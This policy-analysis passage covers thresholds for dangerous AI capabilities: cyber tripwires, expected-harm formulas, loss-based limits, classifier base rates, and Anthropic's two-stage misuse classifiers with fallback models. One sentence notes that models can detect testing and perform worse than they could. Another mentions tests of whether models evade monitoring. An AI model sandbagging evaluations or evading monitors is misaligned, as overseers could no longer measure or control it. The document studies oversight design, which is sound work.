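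| AI research | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Doubles the rate of AI progress, plausibly through automated research |

The companies' thresholds are most similar for models that help people with little training make a known biological weapon. They differ most for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines its High level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by a result, so a model could reach the first without reaching the second. In its earlier policy, Anthropic said the right cyber threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in version 3.0.

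These differences had practical consequences in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme, which gives verified users capabilities withheld from the public. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but Anthropic's scaling policy required no response to that result because the policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities.

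A threshold based on capability lets a developer act before anyone is hurt, and it captures gains from better training methods that a count of operations would miss. But most of the wording in the table is too vague to test. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that on a literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" towards novel weapons. It said this reading did not match the risks its policy was about, and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may well be right about the risks, but outsiders cannot check a threshold if the developer decides what it means after seeing the results.

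Models can also detect that they are being tested and perform worse than they could. Anterola and colleagues suggest that either this or chance may explain Opus 4.6's weaker result in Anthropic's trials with biologists.

### A tripwire that outsiders could check

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for cyberattacks that every company could share. It has several levels, and the lowest applies to any model that completes The Last Ones even once, with a budget of 100 million tokens and the software and number of trials fixed in advance. No model had done this before 2026. They prefer a threshold of any success rate above zero to one such as 5% because companies would find it harder to dispute.

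To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This fails because, with the Clopper–Pearson interval they specify, any success puts the lower end above zero. One completion in ten, for example, gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would therefore reach the lowest level in about 40% of ten-run tests. A regulator could require the lower end to exceed 2%, which takes two completions in ten, but would then have to justify choosing 2%.

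The higher levels matter more now that both Astra models have solved Zero Energy, AISI's harder network. One of these levels covers models that find and exploit unknown flaws on their own, and the highest covers those that break into well-defended targets from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues believe that AI systems have already reached the level for finding flaws, at least in open-source software, where a group of coordinated agents called TitanCA found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. They would keep the two abilities separate because models improve at them at different speeds.

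### Attempts, success and harm

A test result does not tell a regulator how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues build these into a calculation of expected harm. For one kind of attack,

$$E = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the average harm per success. The model is responsible only for the difference between the world with it (subscript 1) and the world without it (subscript 0):

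$$\Delta E = N_1 P_1 h_1 - N_0 P_0 h_0$$

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A new model then attracts more criminals and makes them better at the attack, raising the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%. The expected harm rises to $360 million a year. Of the $160 million the model added, $100 million comes from the original 10,000 attempts, which now succeed more often, and $60 million comes from the 2,000 new ones.

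These figures assume that anyone can use the model through a public service. For other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor $s$, which is 1 for public access:

$$\Delta E_{\text{release}} = s \times \Delta E_{\text{public}}$$

If the developer offers the model only to vetted customers, and this reduces exposure to a tenth, the model adds $16 million a year and the total is $216 million. The regulator must apply this factor only to the $160 million that the model adds, because vetting customers cannot prevent crimes that don't involve the model. Multiplying the whole $360 million by a tenth would give $36 million, far below the $200 million that criminals cause without the model. The notation in Anterola and colleagues' general formula could be read either way, but in their tables they apply the factor only to the added harm.

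The exposure factor can also be greater than 1. Anterola and colleagues use 2 for an open-weight model, because users can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. In the example, publishing the weights would add $320 million a year.

They break the factor down into parts that an auditor could examine:

$$s = A \times C \times T \times D + L$$

$A$ is the attackers' access compared with public access, $C$ is how much of the model's capability they keep, $T$ is how much they can use it, $D$ is the chance that monitoring misses them, and $L$ allows for leaks such as a stolen copy. Suppose one in five would-be attackers gets through the vetting with the model's full capability, at half the usual volume, and monitoring misses half of them. If leaks add 1%, the factor is $0.2 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.06$. The regulator can also start from a limit on harm. To keep the added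 harm below $50 million a year, exposure would have to be no more than $50/160$, or about 31% of public access. This would give the developer a definite target for its identity checks and monitoring.

### The estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply this method to a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide the total among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate how many more attempts the model would cause and how often those would succeed.

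| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the developer only | under $0.01 billion |

They use $1 billion as a reference point because it is the property-damage figure in the California and New York laws. They acknowledge that it does not match their own measure, since the laws count a single incident and they count a year of many small crimes. To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Their estimate for vetted customers meets this target, but it relies on exposure factors that they made up as a starting point and that no audit has measured.

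The dollar estimate has other serious weaknesses. It counts only new attempts and leaves out any gains existing attackers get from the model. If all attackers in the three least sophisticated of its five tiers succeeded as often as the new ones, the total would rise by about $96 billion. The estimate also ignores what defenders gain from the same model. Anterola and colleagues calculate that defences which stopped three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes like phishing would lower the total for public access to $30.7 billion. They use a 60% success rate for attacks on large companies, which comes from The Last Ones, a test with no human defenders. When they instead multiply the estimated chances of success at each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%, and they do not resolve the difference.

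The method also does not show where to draw the line. Anterola and colleagues calculate that even a model that never completed The Last Ones would add about $49.9 billion a year, fifty times the reference figure. They therefore justify their lowest level by the change from no completions to some, and they say that level would stand even if the dollar figures were wrong. This lets them offer a provisional standard for cyberattacks despite such uncertain estimates.

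The total is also misleading as a measure of strategic harm. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. The two most capable tiers of attackers, which include states, account for only about $0.25 billion of the $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that Mythos Preview would not help states much, because their operations depend on rare access and long periods of secrecy. The $500 billion baseline also leaves out the theft of intellectual property, and with it much of the damage from espionage.

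Vetting customers works least well against states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The exposure factor for vetted access is 0.09 for states and 0.001 for the least skilled criminals. A regulator should therefore calculate expected harm separately for each kind of attacker, since a combined total could fall sharply because of a drop in fraud even if espionage barely fell.

### Why there is no number for biology

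The same formula applies to biological attacks, with deaths in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues do not put numbers into it. For cybercrime, researchers have breach reports, insurance claims and victim surveys, and they can correct a bad estimate when new data arrive. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that none of the formula's three quantities has a reliable record, so nobody can check experts' estimates against what happened.

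An attacker would also have to get through several stages, from planning to release, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where each $p_i$ assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. If a novice already has a 50% chance at the planning stage, a model can at most double the product by making planning certain to succeed. If the same novice has a 1% chance at a stage that needs laboratory skill, help there could increase it up to a hundredfold. Models already score near the top on tests of planning, so further gains on those tests reveal little about the danger. The physical stages matter most, and they have the fewest tests. Where there is more than one way to complete a stage, the attacker's chances are better than the estimate for any single way suggests.

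The Last Ones, a cyberattack test from an independent body, covers a whole attack and still left room for models to improve when Anterola and colleagues wrote. They found no biological test with all these qualities. The closest are Anthropic's trials with experts, which cover most of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In those trials, Opus 4 raised scores to 1.82 times those of the comparison group, and Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times. Anthropic had named a doubling in advance as a warning sign, but the groups were too small for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful.

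Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the threshold they would use if they had expert estimates that nobody has yet collected. Panels of experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with ranges of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates many times over. The threshold might be a doubling of the chance of success at the 90th percentile of the results, provided that the increase came mainly from the physical stages.

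A regulator who waited for a record of biological attacks could act only after people had been harmed. Until the expert estimates exist, a threshold based on tests and uplift trials is the best available option, even though it will sometimes restrict a model that would not have hurt anyone.

### A threshold for the speed of AI research

Automated AI research has no single path to harm that Anterola and colleagues could model, so they measure how fast models improve. Their threshold is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. They get this by comparing two of the companies' policies. OpenAI's requires a fivefold speed-up for "several months", which they take to mean three, and Anthropic's requires a doubling, which they measure over a year. If $r_0$ is normal progress per year, the progress beyond normal is the same in both cases:

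$$(5-1)\,r_0 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = r_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (2-1)\,r_0 \times 1 = r_0$$

They choose the fivefold version because a model has to be more advanced to reach it, so all three companies should be able to accept it as a minimum.

To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. If a company's latest model has a score of $C_n$ and its model from $k$ releases earlier has a score of $C_{n-k}$, the rate of progress is

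$$r = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

where $t$ is the release date. The company crosses the threshold if $r/r_0$ is at least 5 and the two models came out at least three months apart.

On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and, 134 days later, Mythos Preview scored 161, an increase of 43.6 points per year. The rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 16.4 points per year. Progress therefore sped up by a factor of 2.66, which does not cross the threshold.

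The estimated speed-up depends heavily on which models one compares. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) gives Anthropic's own estimates for the same period, which are 1.86 times if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview.

The choice of normal rate matters even more. Anterola and colleagues would accept either the trend for 2024 alone or the trend from 2018 to 2024. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, their earlier rate was about 8.6 points per year, and Mythos Preview represents a speed-up of just over five times, enough to cross the threshold. This calculation is rough because Anthropic's scores and Epoch's are not directly comparable, but it shows that a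 rule must specify the baseline period as precisely as the multiple.

A company that quadrupled its rate of progress and kept it there would never cross the threshold, even though it would make four years of normal progress every year. A second limit on total progress over a longer period, such as two years of normal progress in one year, would catch such a company. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when training finished. Establishing that date may require an outside audit.

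The index cannot show what caused a speed-up, either, and a company might just have bought more chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) provides some of the missing information, including how much of the company's research its AI systems do and how it divides its computing power. The cause matters for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating, since a model that does research can help build a successor that is better at research. But any speed-up would give defenders less time to prepare, so a regulator could reasonably start a review before establishing the cause.

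### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure of progress. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower figure is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

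Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they would help its competitors. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under their proposal, developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

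Many tests become useless once models score near 100%, but perplexity measures prediction, which can keep improving for much longer. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, when there is still time to prepare safeguards. Unlike compute, it also reflects better methods. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee gives this as the reason to prefer perplexity, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute.

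In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If the five-times rule used loss instead of the capabilities index, OpenAI would have crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits it used little text for the test, but he doubts that this explains the change.

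Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found it inadequate as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from its results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

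| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit that required safeguards below a loss of 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A limit on loss could also make matters worse by encouraging developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

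Kaplan's figures rule out a limit based on loss alone. But by his own account, Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two disagree less than the headlines suggest. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. This combination would have caught o3, but a score at the end of training comes too late to help a developer decide whether to continue training.

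Loss could be a useful first filter alongside compute. A developer would have to test any model that crossed either threshold, so a model like GPT-4.5 could require testing because of its loss even if an efficient training method had kept its compute low. Because a model like o3 could still cross neither threshold, the developer should also have to repeat the tests after any large round of reinforcement learning.

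At present a regulator could set a limit on loss only for one company at a time. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code and Anthropic on different data, and companies also divide text into tokens differently. Calculating loss per character would remove the effect of different tokens. To compare companies fairly, an independent body would also have to choose the test text and keep it secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a low loss without building a better model.

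## Setting the cut-off when both kinds of error are costly

Whatever a regulator or company chooses to measure, any cut-off it sets will cause some mistakes. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* argues that any policy for refusing cybersecurity requests will turn away some honest users and help some attackers, because both groups use the same network scanners and debugging tools. An attacker can also claim to be testing his own system, or split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. For example, a port scanner, which looks for ways into a machine, is little more than a loop and some code that opens a connection.

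### What a flag means when danger is rare

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. People then review every flagged account and uphold 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones. These numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to the error rates of deployed classifiers.

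| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 5,000 | 1 in 54 |
| Still flagged after review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The classifier flags about 5,095 accounts and is wrong about 53 of every 54. It makes few mistakes per harmless account, but there are so many harmless accounts that those mistakes swamp the correct flags. If $t$ is the share of dangerous accounts it catches and $f$ is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, then

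$$\text{odds of danger after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Here $t/f$ is 190, so a flag raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:53. That is a large increase, but the odds are still low because they started so low.

If 5% of accounts were dangerous, about 91% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) contrasts ordinary abuse on a social network, which might involve 5% of accounts, with child sexual abuse, where the share of offenders' accounts is probably orders of magnitude smaller. A developer that tested its classifier on a sample with many dangerous accounts could therefore greatly overestimate the share of flags that would be correct in use.

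Overall accuracy is misleading too. The classifier in the example classifies 99.5% of accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.99%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of dangerous cases caught. It also recommends relating false positives to the base rate, so that readers can see how much work these errors will cause.

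Computer security has had this problem for decades. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that detecting intrusions requires a very low rate of false alarms. Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still raised a false alarm in about one harmless case in a hundred, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand. Even engineers who know the theory can underestimate the effect of base rates. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a system for spotting attackers who use a computer's own built-in commands. Its developers got far more false alarms than they expected and only later traced this to the base rate. They judged it better to have analysts sift through many false alarms than to tune the system more tightly and miss real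 attacks.

In the example, human review reduces 5,095 flags to about 186. But it also clears nine or ten dangerous accounts, so 14 or 15 of the original 100 are now missed. At half an hour per account, the review would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

The review also assumes that reviewers wrongly uphold only 2% of the flags on harmless accounts, even though these flagged accounts are the harmless ones that look most like attackers. A reviewer who would wrongly flag 2% of ordinary accounts might uphold 20% of these flags, and then only about 8% of the remaining flags would be correct. Reviewers who read the same requests as the classifier may repeat its mistakes. They will do better with new information, such as a hospital's confirmation that it employs the person testing its network.

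### The cost of a wrong flag and the cost of a miss

Whether a 1-in-54 chance of danger justifies blocking an account depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the account is dangerous, $c_F$ the cost of blocking a harmless account and $c_M$ the cost of missing a dangerous one. Blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$, and leaving the account alone has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

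$$(1-p)\,c_F < p\,c_M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a wrong block costs $5,000 in lost work and a miss costs $95,000, the company should block an account when the probability of dangerous use is above 5%. The classifier's flag alone implies a probability of 1.9%, so it is not enough to justify a block, but the company should block an account that is still flagged after review.

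Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version of this rule and applies it to card payments. A bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves an honest one. If it refuses an honest payment, it loses $20 because the customer is annoyed, and if it refuses a fraudulent one, it gains $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%, so it can be right to refuse a payment that is probably honest. A company that runs an AI model has the same reason to use different cut-offs for a homework program and for the control software of a power station.

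Medical researchers derived the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill, although doctors have not widely adopted it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who does not. $B$ is the difference that the treatment makes, and the cost of a miss should likewise include only the harm that a block would have prevented. Suppose a blocked attacker would switch to an open-weight model and do four-fifths of the damage anyway. The block would then prevent $19,000 of harm instead of $95,000, and the cut-off would rise from 5% to about 21%.

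The cut-off also depends on who sets it. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the decision-maker cares about the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A company that bears all the harm from a wrong block but only a tenth of the harm from a miss would set its cut-off at about 34%, far too high for everyone else. An official may set it too low, because the public will blame him for an attack but will probably never hear about the research he prevented.

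### When the possible harm is enormous

Now suppose that a miss costs $10 billion, the level of damage that Karnofsky used for his tripwires. The cut-off falls to one in two million. Five of the 994,905 accounts that the classifier did not flag are dangerous, so an unflagged account has about a 1-in-199,000 chance of being dangerous. That is above the cut-off, so a company following the rule would block every account, including the unflagged ones.

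The expected cost of a miss is much lower than the cost of the worst case, because most people who want to cause a catastrophe would fail even with a model's help. If one dangerous account in 100,000 would succeed because of the model, the expected cost of a miss is $100,000 and the cut-off returns to about 5%. But nobody knows this probability well, and if it were one in 10,000, the cut-off should be about 0.5%. For biological attacks, researchers have no reliable record of attempts or successes, so plausible cut-offs could range from one that blocks almost nobody to one that blocks almost everyone.

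A wrong block can also do far more than $5,000 of damage if it leaves a flaw in the hospital's network for criminals to find. A regulator who counts the catastrophes that could follow from wrongly allowing a use also has to count those that could follow from wrongly blocking one.

### Responses short of a block

The pressure to block everyone comes partly from having only two choices, allowing a request or blocking it. A company could also delay a request while someone reviews it, or give the user a weaker model. These responses prevent less harm than a block but burden honest users much less. The figures below are again illustrative and use the same values for blocking as before.

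| Response | Cost if the user is harmless | Harm prevented if the user is dangerous | Best when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | $0 | $0 | below 0.03% |
| Delay and review | $20 | $60,000 | 0.03% to 0.9% |
| Weaker model | $200 | $80,000 | 0.9% to 24% |
| Block | $5,000 | $95,000 | above 24% |

The company can now act at a probability of 0.03%, where a block would have been a clear mistake. It also needs much stronger evidence to block anyone, with the cut-off rising from 5% to 24%, because the weaker model already prevents most of the harm. Blocking an account costs an extra $4,800 and prevents only another $15,000 of harm. An account flagged by the classifier would get the weaker model, and one still flagged after review would lose access.

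*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) is a model for setting these cut-offs. It calculates two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the test result should decide. The range in which testing is worthwhile depends on how reliable and how risky the test is. Similarly, a company's reviews are worth using for very few accounts if they are slow or careless, and for more accounts as they become faster and more accurate.

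Irregular lists five responses to a suspicious request: allow it, allow it and monitor, allow it after verification, refuse it and monitor, or refuse it. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations to show how people use its models. Anthropic was similarly cautious and did not let the tool trigger automatic enforcement by itself, because its groups can include innocent users.

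Mild responses can still do harm or fail to prevent it. A day's delay hardly matters to a student but could be disastrous for a hospital trying to stop an attack in progress. A weaker model may still be strong enough for a criminal looking for thousands of badly protected companies. And if the possible harm is large enough, even the cut-off for the mildest response falls below the base rate, so everyone has to wait for a review. That is still much better than blocking everyone, provided the company can afford the reviewers.

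### Fixed numbers and judgements of purpose

The calculations so far work only if someone can estimate the danger in each case. Lawmakers can replace that estimate with a fixed number, or tell officials to judge each case by its purpose. Legal scholars call the first approach a rule and the second a standard.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. A restaurant's ban on dogs excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, admits a bear. Both rules are over-inclusive because they exclude some harmless cases, and under-inclusive because they allow some harmful ones. If staff ignored the ban whenever it seemed not to serve its purpose, it would be only a rule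 of thumb.

A company might, for example, let unverified customers scan no more than 100 outside systems a day. Customers would know what was allowed, and the company could enforce the limit automatically. But the limit would stop a security firm from scanning the systems of its 200 clients in one day, while allowing an intelligence service to scan one foreign ministry. A ban on scanning to gain unauthorised access would treat both correctly, as long as the company knew what they intended.

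Judging a use by its purpose also gives a great deal of power to whoever does the judging. Schauer compares a police officer who can fine drivers for exceeding 55 miles an hour with one who has orders to "ensure safe driving". The second officer decides what counts as safe, while the first has to measure a car's speed. An official with similar discretion over AI could approve a friendly company's research and call a critic's work suspicious. Users can also abuse the arrangement by inventing a respectable purpose.

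Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards mainly by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle most of a rule's content in advance, while a court or an official works out what a standard requires after people have acted. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write but less to apply. If a rule costs $2 million more to write but saves $50 on each decision, it pays for itself after 40,000 decisions. A company that sorts a million accounts would pass that number, but a regulator that reviews thirty new models a year would need more than a thousand years to reach it. This is a good reason to use fixed rules for accounts and requests, and to rely more on judgement when deciding whether a developer may release a model.

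Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule written in advance can include exceptions, such as a higher scanning limit for verified security firms, that make it fit more cases. AI may also change the costs, since a classifier can apply a vaguely worded policy to millions of requests very cheaply. But users would struggle to predict the results, and the classifier would have only the information about their purpose that they had revealed.

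A company can also combine a rule with some discretion. Schauer describes decision-makers who judge each case on its merits but also weigh the value of having a rule. They might exempt a freelance researcher who finds flaws in free software, after considering how many other people would then ask for an exemption. Schauer notes that, under a rule banning dogs, letting in a guide dog seems to take less authority than extending the ban to bears. By that reasoning, a company's staff could grant exemptions, but only the regulator could add prohibitions. He adds that this depends on which misuse of authority one fears more. Where the danger is strategic, wrongly granting an exemption may be the worse mistake.

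### Lists, quantities and purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to separate weapons from a large chemical industry that uses some of the same substances. It uses a general test of purpose, supported by lists of chemicals and quantity limits. Under Article II, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives the example that police cannot justify nerve gas as a means of capturing escaped prisoners, because the type of chemical doesn't fit the purpose, even though the purpose is lawful.

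The lists, called Schedules, identify chemicals that need monitoring. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that Schedule 1 covers substances with few peaceful uses, although laboratories use one of them, saxitoxin, to calibrate tests for shellfish poisoning. No country may make more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year or hold more than one tonne at any time. The other limits mostly decide who has to declare their work and whom inspectors may visit:

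| Chemicals | Example of ordinary use | Declare above, per year | Open to inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, a Schedule 2 chemical with its own limit | Making a medicine | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 precursors, such as thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
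| Unlisted organic chemicals, total | Many | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

*Thresholds*, published by NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, says the inspection limits are generally ten times the declaration limits. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) tells British sites to declare in advance if they expect to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. For most companies, then, exceeding a declaration limit means filling in a form. Because a false positive is such a small burden, the convention's limits can be low enough to cover thousands of ordinary plants.

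Staying below a limit does not make a weapon legal. OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) states that the Schedules are not a definition of chemical weapons, and the U.S. government's analysis explains that the broad definition is meant to cover chemicals nobody has invented yet. The test of purpose therefore covers chemicals the lists miss. In the same analysis, the U.S. government expected most countries to concentrate on the Schedules anyway, presumably because a list is much easier to check than someone's intentions.

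*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the convention as a model for AI because it works even where harmful use is hard to tell from legitimate use and producers can easily hide what they are doing. Its structure is worth copying. A law on AI could list dangerous capabilities, require reports above certain levels of computation or use, and forbid strategically dangerous purposes whether or not the capability is listed.

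But the quantity limits would be much harder to apply to AI. An inspector can work out roughly how much thiodiglycol an ink factory needs and ask about any excess. Nobody can say how many tokens a hospital needs to test its network, and a single flaw found with a few dollars' worth of computation may be enough to break into a ministry's network. Anyone who has a model's weights can also make more copies without using anything up, which isn't possible with a tonne of phosgene.

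The lists would also go out of date faster. A chemical keeps the same structure, so it stays on its Schedule, but a model can gain a listed capability from better tools or a larger budget. AI is also making the chemical lists less reliable. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, warns that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, and that AI could help someone find ways to make known weapons from unlisted ingredients. Monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss part of the activity when a user designs a molecule with AI and has a remote, automated laboratory make it, so the advisers want governments to also look for digital signs, such as unusual patterns of queries.

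Verification is another difficulty. Wasil and colleagues (2024) studied nuclear, chemical and biological security agreements for lessons about AI, and stress the importance of robust verification. Chemical inspectors can visit a plant and take samples. Inspectors could examine an AI company's records, but these would not show how people use an open-weight model on their own computers.

The largest difference is political. The convention's members have agreed never to use chemical weapons, so its test of purpose rests on a shared idea of which purposes are forbidden. Governments have no such agreement about breaking codes or hacking a rival's networks, and many pay intelligence services to do both.

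## Sorting single requests into allowed, watched and blocked

A company that runs an AI model cannot wait for governments to agree on which purposes to forbid, because its users expect answers within seconds. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it sorts requests to Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two products share one underlying model and differ only in which requests Anthropic lets it answer. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, while only vetted users get Mythos 5, which lacks some of them.

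### How a classifier reads a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a cybersecurity check with two stages. As the model processes a request, it produces internal values called activations. A small program called a probe checks these values in all traffic for patterns associated with cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the conversations that the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the response. Anthropic trained the second model on harmful exchanges, including attacks generated by other AI systems, and gave extra weight to long tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. The probe presumably needs much less compute, which would explain why only the probe runs on all traffic.

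These checks cover more than the user's latest sentence. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which describes a later model with the same two-stage design, reports that they also cover memory, files, search results and connected tools. Something in a folder could therefore trigger a block even if the user's question about the folder is harmless.

When the classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal and a reason by default, but they can choose the fallback instead.

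An honest user loses less from a fallback than from a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap is only a rough guide to what users lose. A fallback also limits what an attacker gains. The classifiers triggered consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 would have. Since Opus 4.8 is already available, such requests add almost no risk as long as the classifiers flag them.

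Anthropic also watches the conversations it allows. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system instructs Claude to state whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused, and to assign a priority score for human reviewers. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

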